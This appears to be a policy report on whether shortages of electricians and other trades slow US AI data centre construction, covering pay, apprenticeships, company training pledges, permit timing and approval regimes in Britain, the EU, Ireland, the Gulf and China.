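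Employers who can't hire more people can ask their existing crew to work longer, but long hours are weak evidence of a shortage because developers also pay for overtime to open sooner. The evidence on hours comes from union branches, not national statistics. In northern Virginia, a journeyman (an electrician who has finished an apprenticeship) earns about $59.50 an hour, or a little over $120,000 a year. Fore says overtime or a foreman's job can bring that close to $200,000. If overtime pays time and a half, reaching $200,000 through overtime alone would take about 56 hours a week.

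A contractor's backlog is the work it has agreed to do but not finished, usually measured in months. When workers are scarce, backlogs grow and contractors can be more selective about new jobs. ThinkSet reports that in northern Virginia, Texas and Arizona, contractors may refuse to bid unless the contract lets the price rise with the cost of labour and materials. This suggests they have plenty of other work and expect wages to rise. Backlogs can also grow because equipment is late, which is common for transformers and switchgear.

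Signs of a shortage are stronger in some regions than nationally. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) found that building costs rose more than 7 per cent in a year in Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9 per cent across the country. Materials account for part of that increase, but suppliers sell many of them in national markets, so local labour is a likely cause of the difference. Oxford Economics also cites reports that specialised workers can double their pay by moving to data centre projects.

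Smaller places may be under more strain than the big hubs. Allen used a government model of where developers might build data centres by 2035 to compare the number of possible sites with the size of the local skilled workforce. Harrisonburg, Virginia, had 23 possible sites for every 1,000 skilled workers, while Dallas-Fort Worth had one. The comparison shows how much the size of the local workforce matters, but it is not a forecast of shortages. It uses a high-growth scenario in which Harrisonburg gets 79 data centres of 36 megawatts each, or 2.8 GW in total.

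Most of this evidence concerns electricians or construction workers in general. There is little separate evidence of a shortage of HVAC technicians. Virginia had 14,660 of them in 2024, and O*NET OnLine's *Virginia Employment Trends 49-9021.00* projects 9 per cent growth over ten years, only slightly above the 8 per cent it projects nationally. The state also had 12,520 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, according to O*NET OnLine's *Virginia Employment Trends 47-2152.00*. Building a few large sites at once could strain either group, but nobody has shown that shortages of these workers delay data centres as often as shortages of electricians do.

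### What happened in Abilene

The best account of a local shortage comes from Abilene, where the Stargate data centre has been taking electricians from homebuilding. In spring 2026 the builder Gene Lantrip told The Texas Tribune that his houses were taking two months longer to build than before the data centres came. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers to the site.

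Scotty Wristen, who owns another electrical firm in the town, lost five workers, some of whom had been with him for years. He could afford to pay $20 an hour, while the data centre paid $35 plus overtime and a daily expense allowance. Wristen began hiring teenagers straight out of school, who make costly mistakes for their first four or five months.

The data centre in Abilene had hired its workers, while homebuilders had to wait. A shortage of electricians can therefore be real without delaying AI projects much, because their developers can outbid almost everyone else. The shortage instead hurts people who need houses and repairs, and ThinkSet expects similar effects on hospitals, water systems and factories. The Abilene data centre also made the housing problem worse by adding to demand, since its construction workers needed somewhere to live.

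Two businesses in one town are too few to show how common this is in a state with about 71,000 electricians, but the large pay gap helps explain why workers moved. Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there, which should spread the competition for workers over more states.

### What the technology companies say

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, has called the shortage of electricians the number one problem slowing the company's data centre expansion in the United States. He said some of the electricians on its sites commute from as far as 75 miles away or move there temporarily. His account is significant evidence because Microsoft builds in many places and can pay more than most employers. But we can't tell from it how many months Microsoft has lost, or whether those sites would have had power if the electricians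 had finished sooner. Microsoft also has some interest in making the claim, since it would benefit from public spending on training.

Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back the completion of some data centres it is building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labour shortages. Oracle denied this and told Fore that its projects were "on schedule and on plan". Even if Bloomberg was right, its report does not show how much of the delay was due to labour.

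### How many electricians does a gigawatt need?

Nobody publishes a standard figure for the electricians needed per gigawatt, but reported crew sizes allow a rough estimate in electrician-years. An electrician-year is one electrician working full time for a year.

A low estimate starts with a 1 GW campus that needs 4,000 workers at its peak. If 20 to 40 per cent are electricians, as at Meta's Louisiana site, the campus needs 800 to 1,600 electricians at the peak. Crews grow and then shrink, so if the number of electricians averages half its peak over a two-year build, the total is 800 to 1,600 electrician-years.

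The estimate for the Louisiana site is higher. The union expected it to need 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for five years, perhaps ten, or 5,000 to 20,000 electrician-years. The site is designed for a little over 2 GW, so that works out to roughly 2,500 to 10,000 electrician-years per gigawatt. However, the leader of the union's local branch said nobody knew how many electricians the site would need.

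Atlanta provides a rough check on how many electrician-years it takes to build a gigawatt of data centres. The union's branch there estimated that members had worked 25 million hours on data centres in five years, before the largest AI sites existed. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 12,500 electrician-years. If a gigawatt took only 800, those electricians could have built more than 15 GW, which is far more than Atlanta had and over half of the roughly 25 GW that all American data centres used in 2024. Some of the hours went on replacing old equipment, and large modern sites probably need less labour per gigawatt because contractors repeat the same design and assemble more parts in workshops. Still, a gigawatt is more likely to take thousands of electrician-years than hundreds.

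The next table shows what this would mean if the United States built 10 GW of data centres every year.

| Electrician-years per GW | Electricians needed at any time | Share of all US electricians |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8,000 | 1% |
| 2,500 | 25,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 12% |

Needing 3 per cent of the country's electricians would be manageable if they could work anywhere, but needing 12 per cent would be a serious problem, especially since many have no experience of high-voltage equipment or large sites. About 65 per cent work for electrical contractors, and many of the rest maintain factories and public buildings or run their own small firms. OpenAI gave a still higher figure in autumn 2025, when it told the White House that its planned data centres alone would need about 20 per cent of existing skilled tradespeople. That figure is hard to compare with the table because it covers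 several trades and may include everyone needed over several years.

Locally, a single site can need more electricians than the union branch has members. The branch around Meta's site has 500 members, nearly all of whom already had work if they wanted it, and even 1,000 electricians would be twice its membership. The Baltimore branch, with 2,400 members, expected a campus near Frederick, Maryland, to need at least 1,000 electricians at first and perhaps 3,000 at its peak. Both sites would have to bring in workers from elsewhere, even though the country has hundreds of times as many electricians as either needs.

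### Can higher pay solve the problem?

Sceptics can argue that this is a local and temporary squeeze that employers can end by paying more. National wages and workers' response give this view some support. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from roughly 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. The union branch that covers northern Virginia has doubled its membership since 2018, to more than 14,700. Some of the new members were probably already electricians at non-union firms, so the number of electricians may have grown less.

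Data centre developers can afford higher wages. At $120,000 a year, 2,500 to 10,000 electrician-years cost $300 million to $1.2 billion. Paying 30 per cent more adds $90 million to $360 million per gigawatt. The union put the budget for Meta's Louisiana site at almost $10 billion, or about $5 billion per gigawatt, so the raise would add roughly 2 to 7 per cent to the budget. A company may pay that to open a few months earlier, since its expensive chips would otherwise sit unused.

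Higher pay for one project mostly attracts electricians from other projects. Brent Moreland, a union representative for the region that includes Louisiana, says that "money is moving that same group of people around the country". Faster permits could make this problem worse. If officials approved several large sites in the same region at once, developers would bid for the same crews, and wages would rise long before the number of qualified electricians did.

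Higher pay can still increase the total number of workers somewhat within a year or two. Most of the openings the bureau projects come from people leaving the trade. Its latest figures imply that about 65,000 electricians leave each year, while only about 20,000 retire, by the estimate Fore cites. Many of the others move to different occupations, and some could stay if wages were better. Experienced workers can also postpone retirement or work longer hours.

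It is harder to judge how long the shortage will last. The Electrical Worker (2025), the union's magazine, predicted that demand for electricians would exceed supply until well into the 2030s and that the industry's cycles of boom and bust would be "little more than a memory". ThinkSet also calls the shortage structural. Factories, solar farms and grid upgrades need the same workers, so demand may stay high even if companies build fewer data centres.

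But electricians have reason to doubt that the boom will last. In the 2008 recession, nearly one in four of the union's construction members was out of work. Jason Dedon, who leads its branch in Baton Rouge, remembers members leaving their regular customers in the 1980s to build a nuclear power station. Those customers turned to non-union firms, and the branch's share of the local market eventually fell from 90 per cent to 3 per cent. A contractor who fears a repeat may refuse to drop hospitals and schools for a data centre, or hesitate to take on apprentices who will need work for decades. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so someone who started in 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031. Snow points out that the busiest years of data centre construction may be ending by then.

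## Which remedies can enlarge the trades in time?

A developer that needs electricians in 2027 can't wait for new apprentices to qualify. The quickest remedies get more hours from existing workers or attract others from other places and jobs.

### Within months: overtime, pay and licences

Overtime adds labour without recruitment. If a crew goes from 40 hours a week to 60, with time and a half for the extra hours, the contractor gets 50 per cent more hours for 75 per cent more pay. Output rises by less than 50 per cent, because tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes. Union electricians already do a lot of overtime on data centres, according to *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026), so there may not be much more to gain.

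Higher pay and travel allowances work almost as fast. The Abilene data centre, for example, hired electricians away from local homebuilders. The staffing company Kelly Services suggests recruiting from telecommunications and utility grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). But a developer that hires from utilities might finish its halls sooner and then wait longer for power, because data centres depend on those workers for their grid connections.

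Licence recognition makes it easier for electricians to move between states, because without it even experienced ones may have to sit another exam. In May 2025 Texas passed House Bill 11, which told state agencies to seek agreements with other states to accept each other's licences. According to the state licensing department's page *Transfer Your Out-of-State Electrician License to Texas*, journeymen who use these agreements must have passed their home state's exam, held the licence for a year and worked at least 8,000 hours (about four years full-time) under a master electrician.

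Texas's recent licence agreements with Iowa, Arkansas and Alabama added fewer workers than they might seem to. The state already accepted journeymen from Iowa and Arkansas, and the new agreements with those two states cover master electricians, who hold a more senior licence that requires 12,000 supervised hours (TDLR (2026); CLEAR's *Texas-Arkansas reciprocity for master electricians*). The Alabama agreement appears to cover both grades, according to an announcement in The Gilmer Mirror. An agreement with Ohio followed in June 2026, again only for masters (TDLR's *Texas Expands Electrician Reciprocity with Ohio to Support Skilled Workforce* (2026)). Extra masters won't do much of the installation themselves, but they can supervise people who do, and data centre builders find experienced supervisors especially hard to hire.

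Cameron Dodd, political director of the electrical workers' union in Austin, told The Texas Tribune that it was too early to see the effects of the reciprocity agreements, though he expected them to help. The agreements can't increase the national number of electricians, since every electrician who moves to Texas leaves another state. They also do little to bring in cooling technicians, because in February 2026 Texas recognised air-conditioning licences from only Georgia and South Carolina, according to TDLR's *Reciprocity at a glance* (2026).

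Faster licensing raises a safety concern, because bad wiring can kill the person who installs it or someone who later uses the building. The concern is fairly weak for Texas's agreements, which keep the exam and the years of supervised work. It would be much stronger if a state let people qualify with fewer supervised hours.

### Within one to two years: modules, short courses and visas

Contractors can move some of the work to factories. Factory workers mount switchgear, batteries and cables on a steel frame, test the assembly and send it to the site. They can do the same with pumps and pipes for cooling. Electricians and pipefitters on site then connect finished modules instead of assembling hundreds of parts. The factory can be in a region with more available workers, and its staff can learn a few repeated tasks without becoming journeymen. Factory work can also start while builders are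 still laying the foundations, which may let the project finish sooner.

Suppose a 1 GW campus needs 2,500 electrician-years of work. If a fifth of that work moves to factories, the site needs only 2,000. The total amount of work may hardly change, but fewer people have to travel to one small town. Factories still need the same scarce transformers and switchgear, and developers have to settle the design early because changing a finished module is expensive. If the existing factories are full, building another takes time.

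Short courses prepare people for narrower jobs, such as laying fibre-optic cable. Meta's America's Workforce Academy offers four weeks of free training in fibre work or general construction, with travel and lodging paid and a guaranteed job at the end. Meta announced the programme in June 2026, and the first class graduated in August (WebWire, *America's Workforce Academy*). Meta plans to enrol about 5,000 people at first (Tolomia, 2026, *AI companies are recruiting electricians and carpenters by the thousands*), as many as it expected to need for construction at its Louisiana site alone.

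Plenty of people apply for training. A fibre course that Meta launched with the property firm CBRE drew 35,000 applications for 1,000 places in its first week (Munis, 2026, *A 5-week course and a guaranteed job*). But a graduate with four weeks' training can't replace a journeyman, so the courses help most by freeing electricians from simpler tasks. Meta would not say how many jobs it would offer, which firms they would be with or whether they would be union jobs (Telecom Live, *Meta funds skilled trades jobs program for AI data center buildout*).

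Foreign workers could arrive already trained, as some of TSMC's did in Arizona. The main American visa for temporary manual work outside farming, the H-2B, has a basic limit of 66,000 workers a year across all industries, although the government has often raised it. Employers must show that their need is temporary and that they can't find enough American workers. Foreign electricians must also satisfy state licensing rules or work under someone who does.

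Immigration enforcement has meanwhile reduced the supply of workers. Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026) cites research from the National Bureau of Economic Research that found enforcement affected construction jobs more than those in any other sector. The finding doesn't measure how many electricians data centres have lost, but enforcement can delay electrical work even when no electricians are removed. If a site loses part of its concrete or roofing crew, the building takes longer to enclose and the electricians start later.

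An immigration raid can also stop a project. In September 2025, immigration agents detained 475 people, most of them South Koreans, at the site of a Hyundai and LG battery plant in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months, which is as much time as some permitting reforms might save.

### After four to five years: apprenticeships

About 135,000 apprentice electricians are training in the United States, according to *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* (2026), testimony to Congress for Independent Electrical Contractors, an association of mostly non-union firms. The apprentices learn on the job and in class, and earn wages from the first day.

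Today's recruits will contribute long before they qualify, even if they qualify after data centre construction peaks. Someone who started in 2026 will be in the third year of training by early 2029 and able to do much of the work under supervision. Timing is a bigger problem for people starting in 2028 or later, who may depend on grid upgrades, factories and housing for work.

Many apprentices never finish. Social Finance's *Reaching one million active apprentices starts with retention* found that 46.8 per cent of Americans who started in 2017 had completed their apprenticeship within six years. AIR's *Improving Apprenticeship Completion Rates* cites a federal completion rate of less than 35 per cent for 2021. Both figures cover all occupations, so the rate for electricians could be quite different.

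The official completion rate is the share of apprentices who finish within a year of their expected date, leaving out anyone who quits during probation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Program Completion Rates* (2026). If 100 people start, 20 leave during probation and 40 finish within that time, the official rate is 50 per cent, even though only 40 per cent of those who started have finished.

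Among Australian apprentices who started in 2019, 71.7 per cent of electricians had finished by the end of 2025, compared with 56.9 per cent of those in refrigeration and air conditioning (Climate Control News, *Trade completions rise except RAC*). Across all occupations, Australian apprentices who dropped out mostly blamed pay, working conditions or personal reasons, according to *Apprentice and trainee completion rates 2025* from NCVER, the country's vocational research centre.

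Keeping more apprentices could add almost as many electricians as recruiting more. Google hopes to help the union and its contractors raise their yearly intake from 19,500 to 30,000 over three years. If 46.8 per cent finish, the extra 10,500 recruits a year will become about 4,900 journeymen, most of them after 2030. Raising the completion rate to Australia's, with no extra recruits, would add almost as many. It would also add them sooner, because some of the apprentices who stayed would be close to finishing.

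The data centre boom may be making it harder for apprentices to finish their training. Ben Brubeck, a lobbyist for non-union contractors, says in Independent Electrical Contractors' *DOL Issues New Apprenticeship Guidance* that data centres are poaching apprentices from the contractors' programmes. Many who leave keep working in the trade, so the country doesn't lose all of their labour, but they may struggle to qualify later in states that require a licence.

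### What the pledged money buys

Technology and investment companies have announced large training goals, but the money behind them varies greatly. The last column divides each pledge by the number of people it is meant to help.

| Pledge | Money | Stated goal | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | About $15 million | 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 apprentices | About $115 |
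| Google, 2026 | $50 million | More than 300,000 trades workers | Less than $170 |
| BlackRock | $100 million over five years | 50,000 plumbers, electricians and HVAC technicians | $2,000 |
| Meta | $115 million in the first year | About 5,000 people at first | About $23,000 |

Google's money comes to less than $170 for each of the 300,000 apprenticeships, which is too little to pay for them. It supports programmes that unions and contractors already run and mostly fund. Half of the 2025 grant went to training centres in places where Google expected shortages, and the rest to recruitment, forecasting and teaching tools, including AI and virtual reality, according to EC&M's *Google and Siemens Invest in Electrical Training to Support Future Infrastructure Needs* (2025). About $20 million of the 2026 pledge is for electricians. The goal in Texas is to train over 1,700 apprentices by 2030, which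 Google says will more than double the expected number of new electricians there. That number equals about 2 per cent of the state's current electricians.

Microsoft's partnership with the building unions is mainly about AI skills. More than 1,500 instructors have taken part, and workers can take free online courses, but Microsoft's *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026) promises no specific number of new apprenticeships. Amazon pays for training centres in Pennsylvania that prepare people to build and operate data centres, and supports Virginia's community colleges. Some of these students will run data centres rather than build them, so they won't relieve a shortage during construction.

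### Federal training policy

In April 2025 President Trump set a goal of one million new apprentices across all occupations. Roughly 700,000 people were registered apprentices in the 2025 financial year, between 313,000 and 336,000 of them in construction. The administration has put more than $229 million in grants towards the goal, or about $229 for each new apprentice if it reaches one million.

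Congress also opened Pell grants, the main federal grants for students from poorer families, to short job courses. The courses must last 8 to 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of teaching. Sherwood thinks the grants are better suited to courses that prepare people for an apprenticeship than to apprenticeships. The final rule came out only in May 2026, so it's too early to measure the results.

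In March 2026 the Labor Department promised to decide on new apprenticeship programmes within 30 days. Like permitting reform, this has limited reach because many states run their own approval systems. A Senate bill, the START Act, would give state agencies 90 days to decide. Non-union contractors say that Nevada, Oregon and Washington can turn down a new programme for reasons such as a lack of local need.

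Apprenticeships were already growing before these changes. Construction programmes had 31.5 per cent more apprentices in 2025 than in 2020, and 26.9 per cent more people completed them. Sherwood overstates the remaining shortfall when she says the system produces only 10 to 13 per cent of the journeymen the industry needs each year. She compares 38,000 to 43,000 graduates with a hiring estimate for all of construction, which includes labourers who need no apprenticeship.

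### Ratios and project labour agreements

Many states limit how many apprentices a contractor may employ for each journeyman. With a one-to-one limit, a firm with three journeymen can take only three apprentices. Allowing two per journeyman would double the limit and could add labour within a year. Sherwood says strict ratios keep small firms out of the apprenticeship system, and asks states to review them without abolishing them. Defenders of strict ratios reply that one journeyman can't safely watch too many beginners, and that some contractors want apprentices mainly because they are cheap.

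The contractors' complaints show that limits on apprentices per journeyman restrict some firms, but they don't show whether looser limits would be safe. Looser limits would probably help homebuilders more than data centres at first, because the large electrical contractors that work on data centres already have many journeymen. To balance safety and labour supply, regulators could relax the limits for simple tasks and keep them for work on high-voltage equipment.

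The other dispute is over project labour agreements, which set wages and working conditions for everyone on a project before hiring begins. President Biden required them on federal construction projects of $35 million or more. Unions say the agreements prevent strikes and give projects access to union members who travel for work. Non-union contractors say the mandates shut out firms that employ nearly three quarters of electrical contracting workers.

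Union programmes train almost 68 per cent of construction apprentices, although only 11 per cent of construction workers belong to unions, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists*. The union sector therefore has about 17 times as many registered apprentices per worker as the non-union sector. But the number of apprentices in non-union programmes has grown by over 60 per cent since 2020, compared with about 20 per cent in union programmes, and non-union programmes train about half of all apprentice electricians. A large site that excluded either group would lose an important source of workers. The federal mandate matters little for most AI data centres, because private companies build them.

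### How approval dates affect crews

The effect of approving several sites at once depends on how many electricians are available and how developers share them. Suppose a region has 1,000 electricians available for data centres, and three sites each need 1,000 electrician-years. For simplicity, electrical work starts as soon as a site has its permits. The table shows the month in which electricians finish each site.

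| Invented case | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits in months 6, 18 and 30 | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| All permits in month 6, one site at a time | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| All permits in month 6, crew split equally | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| All permits in month 6, one site at a time, 1,500 electricians | 14 | 22 | 30 |

If the same 1,000 electricians finish three sites one after another, bringing all the permits forward to month 6 saves no time. If the developers compete for the electricians and each gets a third of them, two of the three sites open later than they would have with slower permits. A region could therefore approve data centres faster and have less computing capacity until they are all open.

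The result changes if contractors can bring in another 500 electricians. With permits still arriving in months 6, 18 and 30, the larger crew would finish in months 14, 26 and 38. Granting all the permits in month 6 would then save four months at site B and eight at site C. Faster permits and more workers can each save more time when the region has both.

Moratoria can also bunch demand for workers. If developers in New York spend the state's pause preparing their sites, several may need electricians at the same time once it ends. Officials could reduce the peak by agreeing staggered start dates with developers. This would add little delay if there were too few workers to build every site at once.

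Predictable approval dates help contractors line up workers, even if approvals come no sooner. If a permit might arrive in month 6 or month 18, a contractor that reserves 500 electricians for month 6 may have to pay them to wait or let them take other jobs. With a reliable date, it can book travelling workers, order modules and take on apprentices in advance. Matt Paules, construction and maintenance director of the electrical workers' union, says the union works with Google to identify projects "as far in advance as possible" so that it can have enough workers ready (IBEW). BAAJA's deadlines and FAST-41's published timetables could make federal permits easier to plan around, but county board votes would still be hard to predict.

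## What do other countries' faster approvals show?

American federal officials can't overrule a county zoning board or issue a state air permit. Governments elsewhere control more of the process, so their experience could show what happens when approvals come sooner. As of December 2026, there was no clear evidence from these countries that AI data centres had opened earlier because of faster approvals. Most of the reforms are recent, and several leave the slowest steps largely unchanged.

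### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025, promising faster planning decisions and better access to electricity in chosen areas. Each site must show that it can support at least 500 MW of AI infrastructure, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. The five zones are in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the country needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030.

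In Britain, a developer normally needs planning permission from the local council. Under the main English reform, a developer can ask a minister to move the decision to the national system for major infrastructure, where the Planning Inspectorate examines the application and a minister decides. Under such a system, a town like Peculiar, Missouri, could not have blocked a data centre by changing its zoning code.

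Developers can already use this route, although the policy that will guide decisions is unfinished. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) is open for comment until 8 January 2027. On 4 December 2026 ministers issued a direction for a campus in Norfolk (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk*, 2026). The direction settles who will decide, but the developer still has to win permission. The policy applies only to England, though Scottish and Welsh decision makers may take it into account. Three of the five zones are in Scotland and Wales, and those three will therefore benefit much less.

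National decisions can still end up in court. In 2025 campaign groups challenged a data centre near Iver in Buckinghamshire that ministers had approved after the council refused it. The groups objected that ministers had not required a full environmental impact assessment. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI courses, warns that badly drafted planning rules could lead to more such cases.

Early planning figures, obtained by the property data firm Search Acumen through a freedom of information request, are mixed. South Oxfordshire, which includes the Culham zone, granted eight relevant permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025. North Tyneside, which includes part of the North East zone, granted ten in 2025, up from four in 2024, but many of those projects were in the planning system before the government named the zone in September 2025. The figures are a poor measure of computing capacity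 because a minor alteration counts the same as a gigawatt campus.

The North East zone also shows how easily a government can take credit for earlier approvals. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* found that ten large data centres there had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the zone existed, and that developers planned no others. This account of the finding comes from *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a critical blog post by an adviser to the investigation. The government had said the zone could attract up to £20 billion, but officials later explained that this was an estimate of the extra investment required to use the site's electricity supply, not money that companies had committed.

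The cloud company Nebius agreed to install AI equipment at a campus in Newport, the first such commitment in the South Wales zone. But the construction data firm Barbour ABI reports that approvals have been slower than promised in most of the zones. Andrew Lloyd, who runs Search Acumen, suggests that developers may be holding back planning applications until they know when they will get power. If so, uncertainty about grid connections is causing part of the apparent planning delay.

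### Britain's queue for electricity

Britain has far more requests for power than it could ever meet. Most of the figures in the table come from Ofgem, the energy regulator, and Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power*. They are from different dates and surveys, so they can't be added together.

| Measure | GW |
|---|---|
| Contracted demand in the queue, November 2024 | 41 |
| Contracted demand in the queue, June 2025 | 125 |
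| Data centres in the queue, according to Ofgem's 2026 consultation | about 73 |
| Data centres with a financial commitment and a final investment decision | about 20 |
| Peak demand in Great Britain, 11 February 2026 | 45 |
| Government target for AI data centres in 2030 | 6 |

The 71 data centres with firm financing would use more than three times the government's target. Britain therefore seems to have enough serious projects already, if the grid can connect them. According to HSF Kramer's *UK grid connections reform* (2026), many other projects have no realistic prospect of planning permission or finance and are holding back the data centres planned for the Growth Zones.

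In November 2025 the UK government promised to give important projects priority for grid capacity freed when another project leaves the queue, and to reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point. In a statement to Parliament, a minister added that developers could build their own high-voltage equipment. In March 2026 Computer Weekly described plans for a government list of projects, including Growth Zones, that would move to the front of the queue.

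In the summer of 2026, Ofgem was still consulting on how to remove weak projects from the grid connection queue. Its *Curate* (2026) proposed a commitment fee for data centres and deadlines they must meet to keep their place. Comments closed on 16 September. These measures could free capacity that the grid operator is holding for sites nobody will build. Moving a favoured project to the front of the queue does less for the country, because another project has to wait longer.

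Large sites will also need new equipment, which contractors have to build. On Teesside, National Grid has agreed a deal that could lead to Britain's largest substation, which would serve a data centre (Casey (2026), in *Redcar Data Centre latest*).

### A bargain with developers

The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 resembles some Americans' proposals to exchange faster permits for safety duties, but it covers a wider range of duties. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Data Centre Covenant* that the government offers "faster and more certain delivery". In return, strategic data centres must meet tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. For example, they must agree a plan with local people for spending on things like transport and parks, and publish their energy and water use each year. The tests are voluntary for other data centres.

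British ministers have more to offer in such a bargain than American federal agencies do, because they can influence both planning decisions and the order of the grid queue. But their offer is worth little until the grid reforms work.

The Covenant also tries to make up for limited local contact before the zones were designated. Half of the ten affected local authorities and devolved governments had no contact with the responsible department's ministers or most senior officials before the designation, apart from their formal applications, according to EuropeanPowell. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas. If residents come to see the zones as imposed on them, the Covenant's local spending may not win them over. The government does not intend to slow down. Its growth minister said in November that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure"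 (Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

### The European Union's proposal

The European Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. This would take about €200 billion, most of it private money, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026). The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would require member states that are adding data centres to designate "acceleration zones" for them.

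In each zone, the authorities would carry out the common environmental and planning assessments in advance and issue one baseline permit for the whole area. A developer would then need further permits only for whatever the baseline left out, such as features specific to its building. The authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application. One office would help the developer with every authorisation.

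This design could save developers more time than a deadline alone, because much of the work would be finished before they applied. But a country that takes two years to do that work may have no zone to offer developers until 2029 or later. Officials could also delay the start of the 12 months by asking for more information before they accept an application as complete, much as American agencies can delay the notice that starts a NEPA review.

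The baseline permit would not cover the grid connection. Governments would instead have to analyse each zone's energy needs at least every three years, and grid companies would have to account for the results in their plans. Jones Day also describes priority connections for projects that meet sustainability criteria. Without that priority, a site with an early permit could still wait a long time for power.

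The act is not yet law, so nothing has opened faster because of it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Commission would review the results five years after the act takes effect. It would also have to monitor computing capacity and demand across the EU, which would make it easier to tell whether the zones had worked.

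### Ireland, where the grid stopped new sites

Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2023, and they caused 85 per cent of the growth in demand, according to the CRU, the country's energy regulator. More recently they used roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath (Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*).

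In November 2021 the regulator told grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. It rejected a formal moratorium, but according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the criteria were so strict that they had the same effect. Faster planning permission could not have helped a new site that the grid companies would not connect.

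The rule did not stop data centres from using more power. Their share of national electricity use has risen slightly to about 22 per cent, probably because companies with existing connection agreements kept expanding. Refusing new connections can therefore take years to slow growth, and allowing them again may take just as long to speed it up.

The regulator replaced the 2021 rule in December 2025. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables* quotes the industry's hope that this would end a "four-year de facto moratorium". Under the new rule, a data centre above 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) must provide new generation, on site or nearby, that can run when the grid needs it, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). It must also match at least 80 per cent of its annual use with new renewable power. The grid companies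 must consider whether the location is already short of electricity, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW would need renewable plants with an average output of 80 MW. That means roughly 267 MW of wind turbines, if they average 30 per cent of their maximum output over a year. The developer must also provide up to 100 MW of generation that doesn't depend on the weather. Each plant needs its own planning permission and equipment.

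Planning may therefore matter more in Ireland than it did before 2025. A quicker planning decision was almost no use while grid companies were refusing connections. Now a developer that gets permission for a wind farm or gas plant sooner may be able to connect its data centre sooner. The grid companies had until 31 March 2026 to publish the new application process (CRU), so 2026 was too soon to see new sites built under it.

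### The Gulf states

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the state controls the permits and most of the land and electricity, so a developer with the rulers' support does not have to persuade a county board, a private utility and an independent regulator one after another.

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the first part, a 1 GW site called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and its partners. The companies planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Meeting that date would not show how much time faster permitting saved, because the state also helped provide land, power and finance.

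Besides approval in Abu Dhabi, the project needed permission from the US government, which controls exports of the most advanced chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip uses 2 to 4 kilowatts, including cooling, G42's share would need 70 to 140 MW, less than 3 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. Later licences can raise that limit, but US officials decide when to issue them.

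### China has power but too few advanced chips

China builds electricity supply faster than any other country. According to Anthropic, it added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen GW in the United States. China's addition was nearly nine times Britain's peak demand and eight times what Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need by 2028. Much of the new capacity was solar and wind, which generate far less over a year than they would running constantly at full capacity, and most of the electricity goes to factories, homes and other users. Even so, China has much more room for new data centres than countries where demand has outgrown the grid.

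Chinese officials typically issue construction permits in three to six months. Anthropic partly attributes this to laxer standards and advises the United States not to copy those standards. Fast permitting is unlikely to be the only reason for China's speed. State-owned companies run the grid and can build power lines before customers arrive, and Chinese factories make much of the equipment.

But China can't turn all this electricity into AI computing. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. Export controls also prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. In 2025 about 75 per cent of the computing performance in Epoch AI's dataset of large AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, though the dataset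 covered only part of the world's total.

Suppose a country has the buildings and electricity for 10 GW of AI data centres but only enough chips to fill 2 GW. Faster permits could give it 12 GW of buildings, but it would still have 2 GW of working computers. If its chips also do half as much work per unit of electricity as the best foreign ones, those 2 GW do only as much work as 1 GW of the best foreign chips. Cheap power makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but it doesn't help a country make more of them.

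### What a comparison can establish

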